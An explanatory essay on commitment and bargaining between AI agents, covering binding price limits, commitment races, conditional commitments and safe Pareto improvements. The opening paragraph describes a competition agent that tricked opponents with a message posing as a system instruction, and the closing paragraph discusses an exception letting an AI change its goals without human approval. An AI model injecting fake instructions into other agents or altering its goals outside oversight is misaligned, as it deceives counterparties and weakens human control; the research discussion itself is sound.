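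An agent's secret limit may not stay secret. One successful agent in the MIT competition sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The agent asked them to list three offers, from opening to best, and assured them that the answers would stay private. Many such tricks work because language models are built to follow instructions. The trick hurts a buyer if her agent could pay $20,000 and says so, but she has much less to fear if the agent really can't pay more than $16,000, because she wants the seller to know that.

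### When the other side is a person

The responders in the 12-euro experiment could bind themselves but rarely asked for more than half, perhaps because people resent unfair demands. People may resent such demands more or less when an AI makes them. To study this question, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns to make up to three offers, and each rejection reduced the value of the points.

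People opened with an average offer of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. But they were no more likely to reject unequal offers from the AI. They accepted 86% of its opening offers below 50 points, compared with 85% of those from a person.

In a third version, the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, and people accepted 98% of its unequal offers. An AI that bargains for somebody may therefore meet less resistance than one that bargains for nobody, and the same may be true of human delegates. However, the instructions told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so they had to infer that another person might benefit.

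Because the AI almost always offered 40 points, the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to a demand for 80 or 90. The AI could also improve its offer after a rejection, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to software that can't compromise. They might be angrier at it, or they might treat its limit like a price tag and not take it personally.

### The test that is missing

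None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without a verified limit that the other side can see. Zhu and colleagues' sellers could not check the buyers' budgets. Liang and Xu showed both sides how patient the agents were, but the agents could still accept any offer. In the MIT competition, the prompts differed in many ways at once.

The house sale would be a suitable test. In one version, the buyer's agent could pay up to $20,000. In another, software would block any price above $16,000, and the seller's agent could confirm that nobody could change the software before the talks ended. In a third, the buyer's agent would announce a limit of $16,000 without being bound by it. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the commitment from that of naming a figure, which the 12-euro experiment did not do.

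The comparison would have to include failed talks. If the unconstrained agent always got a deal, and the limit raised the buyer's gain from $3,000 to $4,000 per sale, the limit would raise the buyer's average gain only if more than three in four talks still ended in a sale.

The result is hard to predict from what the models have done so far. Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers kept haggling until time ran out, even though the seller had named a minimum price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents gave way to opponents who knew less than they did and had made no commitment.

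## Should an AI agent want less flexibility?

To gain bargaining power, an AI agent only needs to lose the freedom to accept worse terms when the other side holds out. Suppose a company sends an agent to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to the company from a seller who would accept $14,000. The agent can still obey new instructions from the company and change its offer when it learns something new, such as that the roof leaks. The company has good reasons to want both kinds of flexibility, but the seller could use either one to get the agent to pay more than its limit.

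### Keeping control of a bound agent

A limit that the company can raise at any time gives it little leverage. But the company only has to give up the power to raise the limit, because the seller gains nothing if it lowers the limit or calls off the purchase. It could give up that power until the end of the month and still be able to stop the agent at any moment. The restriction would have to cover the company's money as well as the agent, or the company could stop this agent and send another with $18,000. The company would also be unable to raise the limit for a good deal at $17,000.

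New information is harder to handle. The company can safely let the agent lower its limit if the roof leaks, or raise it with a published index of house prices, which the seller can't influence. Letting the agent pay more to any seller who proves that he can't accept $16,000 would save the sale if his reservation price were really $17,000. But a seller who would have taken $14,000 could then bind himself to $19,000, truthfully prove that he can't accept less, and be rewarded for having bound himself.

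### What a readable agent gives away

Any agent that always makes the best reply to its opponent has this weakness, and it matters more if the opponent can read the agent's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people let their AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first person values a meeting in slot 1 at 3 and in slot 2 at 1, while the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

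Suppose the second assistant reads the first one's code before choosing. It gives in if the code is simply "always slot 1" and otherwise insists on slot 2. This policy never clashes with a program that can't yield, but anyone who expects to face such an assistant should submit "always slot 1" and collect 3. If both people expect to face an assistant that gives in, both submit programs that can't yield, and the two people never meet.

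A designer has a reason to build an agent that can't yield, but the strength of that reason depends on what other designers do. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide a pie of size 1, and each can see whether the other is bound. A bound agent demands 0.8 and gets it from a flexible agent, which keeps 0.2. Two flexible agents get 0.5 each, and two bound agents get nothing. If a fraction *p* of opponents are bound, a bound agent averages 0.8(1 − *p*), and a flexible one averages 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*.

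| Share of opponents that are bound | Bound agent's average | Flexible agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Binding an agent is advantageous as long as fewer than 60% of opponents are bound. If every designer can choose, the share of bound agents rises when it is below 60% and falls when it is above, so it settles at 60%. Everyone then averages 0.32, compared with 0.5 if nobody could bind an agent. The difference comes from the 36% of meetings in which two bound agents reach an impasse.

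Bound agents do less damage when they demand less. If they demand a share *d* greater than half, the same calculation gives a population in which a fraction 2*d* − 1 are bound and everyone averages 2*d*(1 − *d*). With a demand of 0.6, only 20% are bound and the average is 0.48.

A bound agent may also demand more than its opponent can pay. Suppose that a quarter of the time, the other side can afford an equal split but not the demand for 0.8. The bound agent's average falls to 0.6(1 − *p*). A flexible agent that meets a bound one now averages 0.15 instead of 0.2, because some of those deals fail. The population settles with 40% of agents bound, and everyone averages 0.36. If the demand were too high more than 37.5% of the time, a bound agent would do worse than a flexible one even if all its opponents were flexible.

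### Binding before learning

In this example, designers know how many other agents are bound before they choose. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that want to bind themselves before they know much about each other. These agents care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect threats to work and give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. The agent that binds itself first can therefore control the other.

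Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which acts earlier. Both would do better if they learned and thought more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner, while it knows too little to be influenced.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide early on to resist and punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

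The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards of fairness can differ a lot. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the total in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each thinks it is asking only for what is fair, but their claims add up to 117.

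Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming may commit before they are wise enough to do it well, because they have to weigh the value of further thought against the value of binding early. Kokotajlo also argues that AIs might fight over such things even if people rarely do, because an AI may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, may have less reason to fear retaliation, and may care less about its reputation. People's inability to commit partly protects them. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it.

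This argument is about what could happen, and Kokotajlo is not certain that it is a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by committing itself before simulating its opponent. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposed solution might stop slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster. Ignoring the opponent protects an agent from being pushed around, but also prevents it from noticing that the opponent has already committed.

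### Speed, copies and proof

Greater speed helps agents avoid such clashes only if verification keeps up with commitment. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's, like Schelling's buyer and seller whose letters cross. If binding takes a millisecond and verification takes a minute, one AI could bind itself almost a minute after the other without knowing that the other already had.

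A designer whose agent becomes popular has less reason to bind it, because copies of the agent will meet each other. In the earlier example, a bound agent gets 0.8 against a flexible agent but nothing against its own copy. If copies make up a fraction *c* of its opponents and the rest are flexible, it averages 0.8(1 − *c*), while a flexible agent would average 0.5. Binding is therefore worse than staying flexible once copies make up more than 37.5% of opponents. A company that sells the same agent to buyers and sellers could reach that level quickly.

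A seller also needs proof that the agent is bound. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes secure hardware that could provide some of this proof. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer where code can run without the computer's owner reading or altering it. Outsiders can use remote attestation to check which code is running there. Large language models can run this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips with a slowdown of at most 7%. But researchers have broken into such environments by studying the timing of computations and patterns of memory use.

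Even with perfect attestation, the seller would know which model he faces but not what price it will accept. Language models often break limits that exist only in their instructions, so he would learn more from proof that a short program blocks every payment above $16,000. He can understand such a program completely, but he can't predict a model's decisions from its parameters.

The same hardware could make an agent easier to deal with. Schlegel and Sun mainly propose letting agents prove that they have forgotten something. An agent that provably forgets which offers it has refused can't build a reputation for stubbornness, so it has less reason to hold out.

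### Commitments that depend on the other side

An agent could make a commitment that depends on what the other side has done. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies such conditional commitments. A familiar example is a shop that advertises a product for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. Another involves a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off if neither fought. Suppose they can hire "flexible" lawyers, who cooperate only with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. Neither spouse can then do better than to hire one, because hiring a tough lawyer only makes the other's lawyer fight too.

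Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops both charge $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment instead of the resulting price. In the shop example, an advertisement is allowed only if it gives a definite price for every advertisement the competitor could place.

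With a rich enough set of such commitments, any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could guarantee for itself. If two sides have 100 to divide and get nothing without a deal, a split of 50 and 50 qualifies, but so does one of 90 and 10. So the two sides still have to agree on which commitments to make. Kalai and colleagues think that talking beforehand will often be enough, as it is when people choose a contract to sign. But if the two sides want different contracts, they have to negotiate over which one to choose.

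An agent could commit to equal division, sharing equally with any agent that accepts half and refusing every demand for more. If all agents did this, a newcomer bound to demand 0.8 would get nothing, so nobody would gain by binding an agent to demand more than half. But it would be hard to reach that point from the population where 60% of agents are bound to demand 0.8. The first agent to commit to equal division would get half from the other 40% and nothing from the rest, averaging 0.20, while a flexible agent averages 0.32.

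Each AI could instead demand 60% but drop the demand if it verified that the other had made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that an opponent who expects this will make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down. Each AI may therefore still prefer an unconditional demand.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends Kalai and colleagues' approach to players who reveal private information only if the other side makes suitable commitments. A buyer and seller could then disclose their reservation prices without letting a less cooperative opponent exploit them.

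*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler procedure for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all the agents commit, the proposals are binding; otherwise, each agent acts freely. The agents don't have to reveal their code, and no circularity can arise. In a prisoner's dilemma, the procedure makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. In harder tests, agents trained this way learned faster and earned more than agents trained by the comparison methods.

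If agents have no other way to commit, this procedure prevents a race because nobody can bind themselves first. The procedure also suits a prisoner's dilemma better than chicken, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to the outcome without an agreement. In chicken, a player who expects the other to yield has no reason to commit to a compromise.

Language models can also benefit from binding agreements that they negotiate themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of models cross a board by spending colored chips, which they often had to get from each other. Before moving, they could agree on a contract, which either a program or another model then enforced. Models could do better with contracts than with ordinary trading, but there was no contract if they failed to agree on terms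 within eight turns.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also discourage large demands without refusing them all. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an agent that accepts any deal better than nothing and whose code anyone can read. Other agents will offer it only bad deals. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal.

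One way to do this is to refuse at random. Suppose an agent considers half of the pie fair and meets an opponent that demands 0.8 of it. If the agent accepts with a probability just below 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, the opponent averages slightly less than 0.5 and would have done better to ask for half. The agent averages about 0.125, which is less than the 0.2 it would get by always accepting but more than it would get by always refusing.

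The same rule applies in the house sale. If the seller thinks $17,000 is fair and the buyer has bound herself to $16,000, she would gain $4,000 from the sale instead of $3,000. The seller should accept slightly less than three quarters of the time.

In the population where 60% of agents demand 0.8, an agent that refuses such demands at random averages about 0.275, compared with 0.20 for one that always insists on equal shares and 0.32 for a flexible agent. Refusing at random becomes advantageous when designers know about the policy and stop building agents that demand 0.8.

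The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. If A insists on 67 out of 100 and B thinks A should get 50, B can accept just under 75% of the time instead of always refusing. A then averages about 50 and B about 25. A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed an alternative in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. A would get 50 and B would get 33 every time, which is better for B and about the same for A. But each side's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so an agent could threaten to lower the other's payoff without reducing its own.

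Refusing at random is itself a commitment. Once the buyer has bound herself to $16,000, the seller would do better to accept, but he still has to refuse a quarter of the time. A buyer who can't verify that he will refuse that often may expect him to give in. The seller also needs to know how much she gains to work out how often to refuse. Yudkowsky notes that the calculation has to include the other side's alternatives. A buyer who can make the same offer to the next seller loses little from one refusal.

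Yudkowsky assumes a standard of fairness but doesn't say how to find one. If both agents use standards that favor themselves, they will often fail to agree, even though each loses by making its own standard more extreme.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that makes every outcome at least as good for both sides, however they bargain, without requiring them to settle what is fair. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Neither side gives up any bargaining power, and they don't have to agree on who deserves the territory.

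*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 has a third option, to concede. Conceding always gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 does better by swerving than by conceding, so player 2 never concedes in the ordinary game. But 8 is more than the players' combined payoff in any other outcome, so conceding could be useful if player 1 shared the gain.

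The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. These choices determine what they do in the real game and how much player 1 pays player 2.

| Player 1's and player 2's choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
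| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

Each payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. For example, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games, but their average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

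The players could instead toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a player who expected to win would refuse. That player can accept this agreement, though, because winning still yields 5. The agreement also has to keep the clash unpleasant, because removing all the unpleasantness would give both players more reason to dare.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider can help when the players have no unused option like conceding. In the house sale, suppose the buyer and seller each stand firm one time in three. They could agree that if both stand firm, they will still trade but give the whole $6,000 gain to an outside bettor. An impasse would cost them as much as before, so their bargaining shouldn't change. Both stand firm one time in nine, so the right to the $6,000 is worth about $667. They can sell that right in advance and keep about $333 each. They must not make other commitments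 before the sale, because they could raise the price by making an impasse more likely.

These agreements require the two sides to bind themselves jointly and to play the new game as they would have played the old one, but people may play it differently. In the chicken example, a player who yields now gets 3 instead of 1, while the other still gets 5. Someone who resents unequal payoffs may therefore yield more readily than before, which would give the other player a reason to dare more often.

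The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. For example, they could add 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged, or give the extra 2 to player 2 instead. Both agreements would be just as safe. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make choosing between them harder.

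DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. In the scheduling example, two stubborn programs could both propose slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0. Under certain assumptions, each side would always be willing to use a program that guarantees both sides at least what each would get by conceding completely. One assumption is that opponents won't bargain harder against a program because it renegotiates.

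That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that in the earlier population, two bound agents who met got a fallback of 0.2 each instead of nothing. This would help bound agents if their number stayed the same. But a bound agent would now do as well as a flexible one against bound opponents, and better against flexible ones, so every designer would bind their agent, and everyone would average 0.2 instead of 0.32. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes the question of what would assure each side that the other isn't demanding more because it expects a better outcome if bargaining fails.

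A principal can also give its agent a surrogate goal, something harmless for the agent to care about, so that opponents will threaten that instead of what the principal values. The opponent has to believe that the agent has this goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that this seems to require a clear view of how the agent makes decisions. They therefore prefer agreements that a court or other outsider can check afterwards from what the players did, as in the chicken example.

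An AI may also have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, and a rule meant to keep it under human control could prevent this. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal that might limit further conflict. DiGiovanni suggests an exception only for surrogate goals, and only when the AI can't reach any humans. The developers would have to write this exception in advance.
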